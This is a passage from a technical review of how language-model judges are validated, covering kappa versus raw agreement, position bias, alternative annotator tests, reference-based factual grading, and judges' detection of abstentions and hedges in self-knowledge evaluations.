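| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and 11 judges moved by at least four places between the benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that tiny differences change the order, but Llama's drop is too large to dismiss. It matched people's preferences about as well as the best judges did but was poor at identifying the correct answer. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.451 on MT-Bench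 and 0.309 on JudgeBench.

This is a good reason not to choose a judge of factual answers by its agreement with human preferences. JudgeBench may also be a poor guide for choosing a judge of abstentions, because none of the three benchmarks tests whether a judge can recognize that a response admitted ignorance.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192, meaning the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time. It also had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested for reliability, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Both judges gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated, but the order of the answers influenced those verdicts.

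Position bias is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, close to Qwen's 18.9%, but its position bias was only 0.020. The median share of changed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although the share fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Norman and colleagues also found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though they limit the finding to the one comparison prompt they used. They contrast this with work from 2023 that linked 20–40% of variance to length, but the comparison is loose because a correlation and a share of variance are different measures. The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, random variation alone would typically produce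 a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, and longer answers are sometimes better. How the figures were calculated is worth checking before concluding that judges no longer favour length.

From these results, they propose a minimum set of checks before anyone uses a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
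2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times, with the judge's randomness setting at zero and stored responses turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Most of this applies to self-knowledge evaluations, but swapping the order of responses does not apply when the judge reads one at a time. The list also omits sensitivity and specificity, which matter more when one label is rare. The results come from judges with built-in reasoning off or minimal, so they may not hold for the same models with full reasoning.

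### Why the gap on MT-Bench is so large

The main finding of Norman and colleagues is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The average gap was 38.6 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because the benchmark has three roughly balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie). They say that 85% raw agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

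Their formula doesn't give that result. The calculations that follow use their published figures but do not appear in their paper. With chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.775$$

Kappa would fall to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%, far too high for three balanced labels. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it. Chance agreement was 83.6% in the abstention example because the labels were so unbalanced, and with two evenly split labels it would be 50%.

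More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper defines raw agreement to exclude every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa appears to include ties, since the paper describes MT-Bench as a task with three labels, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

Suppose people call a tie in 25% of comparisons and the judge calls one in 5%. The judge matches people on 10% of the comparisons they call ties and 85% of the rest. Counting the ties lowers raw agreement from 85% to 66%. Chance agreement is then about 37%, so kappa is 0.47. The tie rates are invented, but the resulting kappa is close to published values, and Zheng and colleagues found the same drop in raw agreement for GPT-4 when they counted ties. If chance agreement is 33%, raw agreement of 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

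RewardBench offers another check. Chance agreement there is about 50%, because its pairs have no human ties and Norman and colleagues randomised the order. Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement was 94.3%, which should give a kappa of 0.886, and the published figure is 0.879.

If this explanation is right, about half of the gap on MT-Bench comes from leaving out ties and half from correcting for chance. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but evaluators should also say which items each figure includes. A self-knowledge evaluation could produce the same kind of gap by leaving out responses on which people disagreed, many of which would probably be hedged.

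### Whether a judge can replace a human grader

Even a well-calculated kappa isn't enough to show that a judge can replace human graders. The usual argument for replacing them combines three claims: the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, people's labels are the right standard, and the agreement will hold for responses from new models. If all three are true, evaluators lose little by using the judge instead of a person.

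*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of how well a model judge agrees with people. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the others.

For each response, the judge's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the excluded person's score is the share who gave the same label as that person. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of responses on which the judge scores at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person $j$ scores at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats person $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

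$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The test includes an allowance $\varepsilon$ because a judge is cheaper than a person, and a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the test easier to pass. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of people the judge beats, after a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

Ana, Ben and the judge all call the Bergen reply an invented answer, and Carla calls it an abstention. When Carla is set aside, the judge matches both Ana and Ben while Carla matches neither, so the judge does better. When Ana is set aside, she and the judge each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

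This is a fairer comparison than asking whether a kappa of 0.6 is high enough, because it measures the judge against what a person achieves on the same items. But when one label is rare, the basic version can pass a judge that never uses it. Suppose three people agree perfectly and 10% of responses are abstentions. A judge that never assigns the label "abstained" ties with each person on 90% of responses and loses on 10%, so $\rho_j^f$ is 0.90 and $\rho_j^h$ is 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, the judge needs to exceed only 0.85, and with 200 responses it would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and testing a judge that labels abstentions would require something similar.

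*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, which repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It allows a small drop in alpha, and the allowance shrinks as people agree more. In the same example, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.46 and the allowance would be zero, so the judge would fail. The test also works when different people label different items, which is common in large labelling projects.

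The two studies suggest that judges can often replace people, but far from always. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting and found that, on nine of ten datasets, at least one combination passed. This count is generous because a dataset needs only one success out of many attempts. Omar and colleagues counted each pairing of a judge with a dataset separately. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings with the standard prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the judge would pass on another.

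The claim that people's labels are the right standard is harder to test. Calderon and colleagues assume the true labels are unavailable and use the group's labels as an approximation. If everyone in the group wrongly accepted the Bergen reply as an abstention, a judge that made the same mistake would score higher on that reply than one that didn't.

Human graders can also disagree so much that a judge's agreement with one of them means little. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each written solution to a German law problem on a 100-point scale, without knowing who or what had written it. The gap between the highest and lowest grade averaged 23.9 points. A single reviewer's grades had a reliability of 0.63 (where 1 would mean that all the variation came from differences between the solutions), while the average of three reviewers reached 0.84. This supports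 checking a judge against pooled or resolved labels instead of one person's. For factual questions, evaluators can also check the human labels against sources.

The same study tests whether a judge that passes the alternative annotator test on one kind of text also passes it on another. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded 45 solutions: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models alone. Nagl and colleagues grouped the first 30 as human-written and applied the test, measuring how close each grade was to those of the other reviewers.

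| | Human-written solutions (30) | Model-written solutions (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning rate against five reviewers | 0.60 (pass) | 0.00 (fail) |
| Average chance of doing at least as well as a reviewer | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with the average human grade | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Claude Opus 4.7 also passed on the human-written solutions, but all six judges in the study failed on the model-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini's average grade for model-written solutions was within half a point of the reviewers' average because its errors on individual solutions largely cancelled out, so general leniency doesn't explain its failure. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded human-written solutions about 7 points too high and model-written ones 18 points too high.

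The evidence is thin, as Nagl and colleagues acknowledge. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, well below the recommended minimum of 50. With so few solutions, a judge could do better than a reviewer and still not count as the winner. Against one reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well on 67% of the solutions and the reviewer on 33%, but the difference was not significant after the correction. The pass on human-written solutions is also uncertain, with a 95% interval for the winning rate from 0.15 to 0.95, and half of those "human-written" solutions had help from AI. The drop in the average chance from 0.62 to 0.41 is better evidence of a real difference than the winning rate of zero, because it doesn't depend on a significance threshold. But it comes from the same small sample.

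A judge that can't replace a reviewer may still be able to rank models. The five other judges put the 12 tested systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions they passed ranged from 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% for Qwen3.5. This matters for self-knowledge evaluations because they often publish rates as well as rankings.

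All the responses in a self-knowledge evaluation come from models, so a judge's success at grading human writing is weak evidence that it can grade these responses. Evaluators should therefore have people label a sample of the tested models' responses, and a new sample when they add a model that hedges or abstains in an unfamiliar way.

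## Grading factual correctness

A judge given 1903 as the reference answer can grade the reply "The Scripps Institution opened in 1903" just by checking whether the dates match. Without a reference, it needs to have learned the date in training or be able to look it up. If the reply is a three-paragraph history, the judge has to split it into claims, decide which ones matter and find evidence for each.

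| Task | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|
| Matching a response to a reference answer | How names, dates and units can vary, and how much detail the question calls for |
| Deciding whether a response is true without a reference | The fact itself, from memory or a search |
| Checking many claims in a long answer | Which claims are essential, and evidence for every claim it grades |

A judge can be excellent at matching answers to a reference even if it lacks knowledge of the subject, so good results with references are weak evidence that it can grade without them.

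### The SimpleQA grader

OpenAI's grader for SimpleQA is a prompted model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. A response that neither gives the answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted. If the reference is 1903, for example, "I think it was 1904" is incorrect and "I don't know" is not attempted.

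| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain, but I believe it was 1903." | correct | a hedge doesn't matter if the answer is right |
| "Either 1903 or 1912." | incorrect | one of the candidates contradicts the reference |
| "I think 1912, but please check." | incorrect | a hedge doesn't excuse a wrong answer |
| "Early in the twentieth century." | not attempted | the reply neither gives the year nor contradicts it |

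Partial answers are harder to grade. The grading instructions give the example of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The reply "Malia" counts as incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. The first reply presents an incomplete answer as complete, although neither reply contains a false statement. This distinction is sensible for a test of self-knowledge.

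The grader ignores small spelling mistakes in names and doesn't require details that the question already implies, such as the state a city is in. Numbers must be right to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "more than 50k" counts as not attempted. The tolerance therefore depends on how someone wrote the reference, so "1,200" allows a much larger error than "1,203".

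Google researchers revised the benchmark in 2025 as SimpleQA Verified. They cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dealing with questions on which sources conflicted. They also changed the grading prompt and gave numeric references an explicit acceptable range, so the tolerance no longer depends on rounding. Because of these changes, scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

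OpenAI's check of the original dataset gives some indication of how reliable the grader is. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of the answers matched the references. OpenAI attributed half of the mismatches to faulty questions and the other half to the third person's mistakes or the grader wrongly rejecting an answer, so the grader wrongly rejected at most 2.8% of the answers. But OpenAI examined only the mismatches, so it would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted. The answers were also written by a person, which may make them easier to grade than a model's.

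### How well judges match answers to references

In a more recent check, GPT-5 almost always agreed with a human labeller when used as a judge of this kind. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether measures of a model's uncertainty predict its mistakes, and used GPT-5 to label the mistakes. The researchers wrote three types of question: some with a single correct answer, some with several acceptable answers where the model had to name one, and some too ambiguous to answer without clarification. One person labelled 50 responses per model for each type. GPT-5 agreed with them on 98.0% of single-answer questions, 99.3% of multi-answer questions and 100% of ambiguous ones.

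These figures come from an easy test, because the prompt told the tested models to answer in one short sentence. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The study tested five models, which would give 250 responses per type. But no whole number of agreements out of 250 rounds to 99.3%, while 149 out of 150 does. If there were 150 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 98.0% figure would run from about 94% to more than 99%.

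The 100% figure is the least informative. The judge found that the five models asked for clarification in only 23 of 2,695 responses to the full set of ambiguous questions. A judge that labelled every response "answered" would have agreed with the human annotator almost perfectly, so the check shows little about whether GPT-5 can recognise a request for clarification.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows that a judge can have high average agreement with people and still give wrong scores. It compared 13 judges, 11 of them language models, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The task was clear enough that individual people matched the human majority 98.5% of the time. Human agreement was 0.96 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance and is similar to Krippendorff's alpha. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70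 billion parameters, reached 0.87 or 0.88.

Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement with human graders still gave a tested model a score over 10 points away from the human score. The 90% must be an average over several tested models, because a judge's score for one model can't be off by more than the percentage of that model's answers on which the judge and the humans disagree. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for each tested model. Judges with a Scott's pi above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points of the human scores. Ranking the models was easier than scoring them. A program that only checked whether the response contained a reference answer had a pi of 0.64, but it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.99).

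The judges caught some kinds of wrong answer more reliably than others. Among answers from one weak Llama model, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. If a question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, for example, "Edward" and "Mary" are too vague because they leave out the numerals. This matters in a self-knowledge evaluation because a model that is unsure may give a vague answer.

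Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient each judge was. In their model, a judge grades correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise says "correct" with probability $P_+$. This implies

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{right answers rejected} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

For GPT-4 Turbo, $P_c$ was 0.87 and $P_+$ was 0.69, so it would accept about 9% of wrong answers and reject about 4% of right ones. However, the best judges tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances overall. Both findings can be true if most answers are right. At GPT-4 Turbo's rates, false rejections outnumber false acceptances when more than 69% of the answers are right.

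Two checks from 2026 found that judges were too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions with official answers, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. On 10.8% of the answers, the judge rejected what people had accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted what they had rejected. The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the human raters marked 72.0% correct. Many of the answers that only the judge rejected may have been consistent with the reference but not specific enough, which the paper gives as an example of the judge's strictness. Thakur and colleagues found the opposite, with judges accepting vague answers that people rejected.

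The likely reason is that the people and the judges disagreed about how specific an answer must be. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers direct evidence from a check of 200 responses in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The judge disagreed with the researchers' labels on 14 responses, rejecting a correct response in 13 of those cases. But agreement rises from 93% to 95.5% if answers that give only a year count as incorrect. Evaluators should settle such rules and put them in both the judge's prompt and the human graders' guidelines before attributing disagreements to judge error.

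Agreement with other judges doesn't show which standard is right. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as its judge. On 300 answers from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B agreed with human labels on 92.67% and with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 92.8%. The similar figures are reassuring, but the two judges could have made some of the same mistakes.

Giving a judge reference answers doesn't guarantee accurate grading. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave them to M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained for judging. In a pilot on 1,440 multilingual responses, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 77.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

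### Whether checking is easier than answering

Many useful questions have no reference answer, so it would help if a judge could grade responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. The usual argument for thinking it can is that checking is easier than answering. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, because the grid contains everything needed to find a mistake.

The analogy works well for a proof or a calculation with its steps written out, but much less well for a bare fact. The sentence "The Scripps Institution opened in 1903" contains no evidence for the date, so the judge has to rely on memory or look it up. The judge could still have an advantage if recognition is easier than recall, since a model that wouldn't produce 1903 unaided might rate it as more plausible than 1850. But it could rate an invented answer such as 1905 just as plausible, and a self-knowledge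 evaluation most needs to catch false answers of that kind.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,200 responses that experts had graded for correctness. The questions came from the paper's own set of 160 and from a difficult subset of MT-Bench. A judge agreed well with the experts on questions it could answer itself but struggled on those it couldn't, so its overall agreement can look high because most of the questions are easy for it. Agreement improved when the judge received a correct reference answer written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts better when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

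Difficulty could explain part of the first result, because hard questions may also produce responses that are harder to grade. It explains the effect of the references less easily, because adding a reference gives the judge more information but leaves the questions and responses the same. Missing information is therefore probably a large part of the problem.

A judge can also grade answers wrongly when it is able to answer the question itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly graded 14 of 20 mathematics cases because the answers it was grading misled it, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. When GPT-4 first solved each problem on its own and then used its solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. This takes little extra compute, but it works only if the judge's own solution is right. If the judge and the tested model share a misconception,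 the judge's solution will confirm the error.

Newer models know more, and the best of them do well on JudgeBench. But JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct response from a pair, which is easier than deciding whether a single response is true. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) measured what judges knew about a task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Their main concern is that judges can be too generous without one. This is especially harmful in a self-knowledge evaluation because confident errors then count as evidence that the tested model knew the answer.

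The benefit of reference answers varies. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which they modestly raised the best judge's kappa, from 0.63–0.68 to 0.69–0.75. But when the reference was in the language of the task, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, which was not reliably better than with no reference.

### Many claims in a long answer

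A judge can grade a long answer against a list of what a good answer must contain. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), the judge extracts the necessary claims from a source document and looks for each in the answer. It returns "complete" if all are present, "partial" if one is missing and "incorrect" if a claim in the answer is wrong. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which covers questions about company filings, gives the judge the key points in advance. The judge marks each as present, partial, missing or incorrect, and accepts equivalent numbers and dates.

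This approach doesn't fully check the rest of the answer. *Fin-RATE* (2026) instructs its judge to penalise an extra claim only if it contradicts the reference, because a judge without the source material can't check whether the claim is supported. The rule is fair to models that add correct details, but it also leaves fabricated ones unpenalised if they don't contradict the reference. An answer that gave the right founding year for Scripps and then invented a founder could still be graded "correct" if the reference contained only the year.

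To catch the invented founder, the judge has to split the response into claims and check each against a source or a search. Errors accumulate across these checks. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about a third of fully correct 20-claim answers, because $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. Locating errors is also difficult. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for finding cultural errors in long answers, cites work by Sachdeva and colleagues that found only moderate agreement between models and people on which parts of a text to mark.

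People may disagree about which claims are essential. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam, where three human examiners scored the same essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The first gave minimal credit because the essay left out a section of the law that the examiner considered decisive, while the second thought the essay implied that section. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro also marked the omission as a fault, but a moderate one, and gave the essay 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. Similar scores aren't necessarily correct, and this is only one of 15 essays that several examiners graded. For such questions, evaluators have to decide how many marks to deduct for each omission before they can say whether a judge is accurate.

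### Wrong and outdated reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct responses and accept some false ones. Even careful people often get reference answers wrong. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), annotators answered questions about company reports for several weeks, with no time pressure and with instructions to check every answer against the source, and were 82.8% accurate. Some of the hardest questions asked for a company's business segments, which a report may divide by product, region and type of customer.

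The researchers improved the references by running some of the models first and reviewing every answer the judge marked incorrect. This is an efficient way to find cases where the model was right and the reference was wrong. But it can't find cases where the answer and the reference contain the same mistake, because the judge would have marked those answers correct. Reviewing a random sample of accepted answers would help catch them.

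Reference answers written with a model's help also need checking. Goloburda and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 592 questions so that each had a single correct answer. Human reviewers edited 67 and rejected 28, or 16% in total. Their multi-answer questions carry a different risk, because the judge must reject any answer that isn't on the list of acceptable ones, and the list may omit a valid answer.

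In other cases, the question has more than one defensible answer, as with the question from Chern and colleagues about Canada's break from the British Empire. The reference answer was 1982, when Canada gained full control of its constitution, but the question was loosely worded, and 1867, when Canada became a self-governing dominion, is also reasonable. A judge can't resolve this by comparing answers with the reference more carefully. The evaluators have to rewrite or drop the question, or accept both dates.

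References also go out of date. If a reference names the head of an organisation in 2024 and the tested model correctly names a successor, the judge will mark the model wrong. Updating the reference doesn't always solve the problem. If the change happened after the judge's training data ended, the new reference will conflict with that data.

The judge should follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong names and giving the judge candidate answers that matched either the original or the replacement. When the reference conflicted with the judge's own knowledge, its scores became unreliable. The replacements were false, but a true reference that is newer than the judge's training data could cause the same kind of conflict. The judge might then reject a response that matches the reference exactly.

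A judge that overrides its reference will sometimes be right, but if it doesn't report the override, evaluators can't tell whether a label reflects the reference or the judge's memory. It would be better to have the judge grade strictly against the reference and report any suspected error separately, so that a person can check it. Evaluators can also date their references and use the same swapping test on a small sample before choosing a judge.

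### Subjects the judge knows poorly

A judge lacks some facts because little of its training text covers them. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*. Seven models answered 59 open questions, in English and Igbo, about the customs of the Igbo people of south-eastern Nigeria. An Igbo-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each graded the same 1,238 responses from 0 to 2 on several criteria.

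| Criterion | Linguist's mean | Judge's mean | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 59.8% | 0.112 |
| Fluency and grammar | 1.494 | 1.580 | 90.9% | 0.833 |

(Weighted kappa treats larger differences in score as worse disagreements.)

The judge graded the language well but was far too generous about accuracy, giving an average score more than ten times the linguist's. The low kappa partly reflects how rarely the linguist gave any credit. But a judge that gave every response a zero for accuracy would have matched the linguist at least 94.6% of the time, so 59.8% agreement is still poor. The judge may have mistaken fluent explanations for accurate ones.

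The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one human grader, whose guidelines were to choose the lower score when in doubt. Uzor and colleagues also don't say whether the judge received the reference answers. It either received them and failed to use them properly, or had to rely on its own knowledge, which was often inadequate.

Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option in 97.2% of multiple-choice versions of the same questions, but the linguist rated only 26.0% of its own open answers fully accurate. A multiple-choice test would therefore have made it look like an excellent judge of Igbo culture, even though a judge of open answers has no list of options to choose from.

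## Recognising refusals, abstentions and hedges

Judges and simpler programs both tend to mistake abstentions for answers, which makes the tested model look more overconfident than it is. Recognising abstentions should still be easier than grading facts, because it depends more on careful reading than on knowledge of the subject. For example, a judge needs no facts about the Scripps Institution to classify "I don't know when it opened" as an abstention. Hedges are harder to recognise than abstentions because they contain both an answer and a reason to doubt it.

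### Three ways to detect uncertainty

In 2023, Yin and colleagues built a similarity detector that relied on only 16 sentences expressing doubt, including "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate" and "I'm not sure". They picked these by hand from models' replies to 100 questions.

The detector's threshold was chosen by testing it on 100 new replies that were also checked by hand. At a similarity of 0.75, every reply it flagged was uncertain, and it found 85% of the uncertain ones. At 0.70 it found 90%, but about one in ten flagged replies was not uncertain. These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy, because they come from the same replies that were used to set the threshold. All of those replies also came from one InstructGPT model, which is closely related to the models that supplied the detector's reference sentences.

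A second method extends string matching with fixed rules that can assign several labels. For example, one rule might label an explicit non-answer as an abstention, and another might label an answer containing "I believe" as a hedge. Rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time, and evaluators can trace each label to the pattern that triggered it.

The third method, a model judge, can recognise doubt in wording that nobody anticipated, but its labels depend on how it interprets its instructions.

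A model might answer the Verrin question with "Records from that period are patchy, but the institute seems to have opened around 1962." This hedge casts doubt on the date but not on whether the institute exists. Each detector can misjudge the answer in a different way.

| Detector | What it examines | How it can fail on this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to stock phrases | how close short pieces of the reply are to known expressions of doubt | misses the hedge, because "records are patchy" isn't much like any of the 16 sentences |
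| Fixed rules | words and patterns on a list | misses the hedge if "seems" isn't on the list; if it is, the program may also flag "The founder seems to have been popular. The institute opened in 1962." |
| Model judge | the whole reply, under written instructions | accepts the cautious tone as an abstention, although the reply treats the institute as real |

The judge's mistake is understandable, because its instructions may not cover such a reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tells its judge that a model abstains from a question with a false premise if it refuses to answer or challenges the premise, and doesn't abstain if it answers without a disclaimer or a challenge. The reply about patchy records fits neither description, because it contains a disclaimer but doesn't challenge the premise.

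Evaluators can also combine these methods. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, score abstentions with rules or similarity matching first and use GPT-4.1-mini as a fallback. This saves money, but the judge can't correct scoring mistakes on replies that never reach it. They report that their training method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's abstention score by 5.6 points over the standard method. Some of that gain could come from a change in wording, if the training made the model's abstentions easier to match.

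### How often judges miss abstentions

*AbstentionBench* tests 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including unsolved problems and medical cases without the patient's details. The judge answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each reply is an abstention. The definition includes replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question.

To choose a judge, Kirichenko and colleagues independently labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and settled disagreements by discussion. They used half of the replies to improve the judge and the other half to test it. The table gives their results for three judges. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are abstentions, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The last two columns don't appear in the paper, but a test set of 150 replies with 60 abstentions reproduces every published figure.

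| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Abstentions missed (of 60) | Answers wrongly flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 14 | 2 |

The three judges were about equally accurate but made different errors. The two larger ones rarely mistook an answer for an abstention, but missed about a quarter of the abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 8B model because it had the best recall and similar accuracy at a lower cost.

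It would also have given the most accurate abstention rate on this sample. It flagged 58 replies as abstentions when the true number was 60, while each of the others flagged 48. But this is because its false flags and missed abstentions nearly cancelled out, which they wouldn't do for a model that abstained much more or less often. Its advantage in recall is also uncertain, because it found only five more abstentions than Llama 3.3 70B.

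When a judge misses abstentions, the tested model looks overconfident. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 questions that nobody can answer. A judge that misses a quarter of the abstentions finds 45 and counts the other 15 as answers. If it makes no other errors, the published result will show 55 inappropriate answers instead of 40. Evaluators can adjust for this only if they know how often the judge misses abstentions by that model.

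The 88% accuracy figure warrants some caution. Kirichenko and colleagues selected replies to include both right and wrong behaviour by the tested models, so the sample has a different mix from the full benchmark. The sample also leaves out the mathematics and science datasets, and neither of the two models that wrote the replies was trained to reason at length before answering.

*AbstentionBench* reports, as one of its main findings, that training models to reason makes them abstain less. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, averaged over the datasets, but s1.1, a version trained to reason, abstained on only 43%. Judge error is unlikely to explain all of that difference. If the judge found 83% of Qwen's abstentions, the two models' true rates would be equal only if it found about half of s1.1's. But judge error could easily explain a smaller difference between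 two models.

The judge's prompt could also bias its grades. It includes the benchmark's label for whether abstention is the right response, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge influenced by the label would be more likely to call a borderline reply an abstention when the question was unanswerable, and less likely when it was answerable. Both errors would make the tested model look better. A simple check would be to grade the same replies with the label hidden.

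Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge the tested model's reasoning along with its final answer. The reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty, but including it led the judge to label more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. The effect was particularly strong for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A judge can misclassify this habit as an admission of ignorance, which is another reason to grade the final answer separately.

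### Fixed rules compared with human labels

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) used fixed rules instead of a model judge to label each reply as an abstention, a hedge, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong answer. They checked the rules against human judgments and used the labels to calculate part of a score called the Epistemic Honesty Quotient. One component of the score is restraint, the share of replies that abstain or hedge.

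The main analysis covers 14 models and 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented things, events after the models' training data, obscure facts, and documents with the answer removed. Şenol and colleagues fixed the rules before collecting the replies and applied the same ones to every model and provider.

Two people then labelled 560 replies, ten from each model for each group of questions. They didn't know which model had written a reply, which label the program had given it or what the other person had chosen. They disagreed on 25 replies, and the corresponding author later settled these with some help from AI. The table shows Cohen's kappa for all four labels and for a simpler choice between restraint and a substantive answer.

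| Comparison | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| Program with the resolved human labels | 0.414 | 0.667 |

The people agreed closely with each other even when using four labels, so vague definitions alone don't explain the program's poor result. Şenol and colleagues found that the program was especially bad at identifying hedges, and they avoid drawing conclusions from how it divided answers between hedges and abstentions. The study shows which labels are hard to assign by rule, but it doesn't test how well a model judge would assign them, because the program wasn't a language model.

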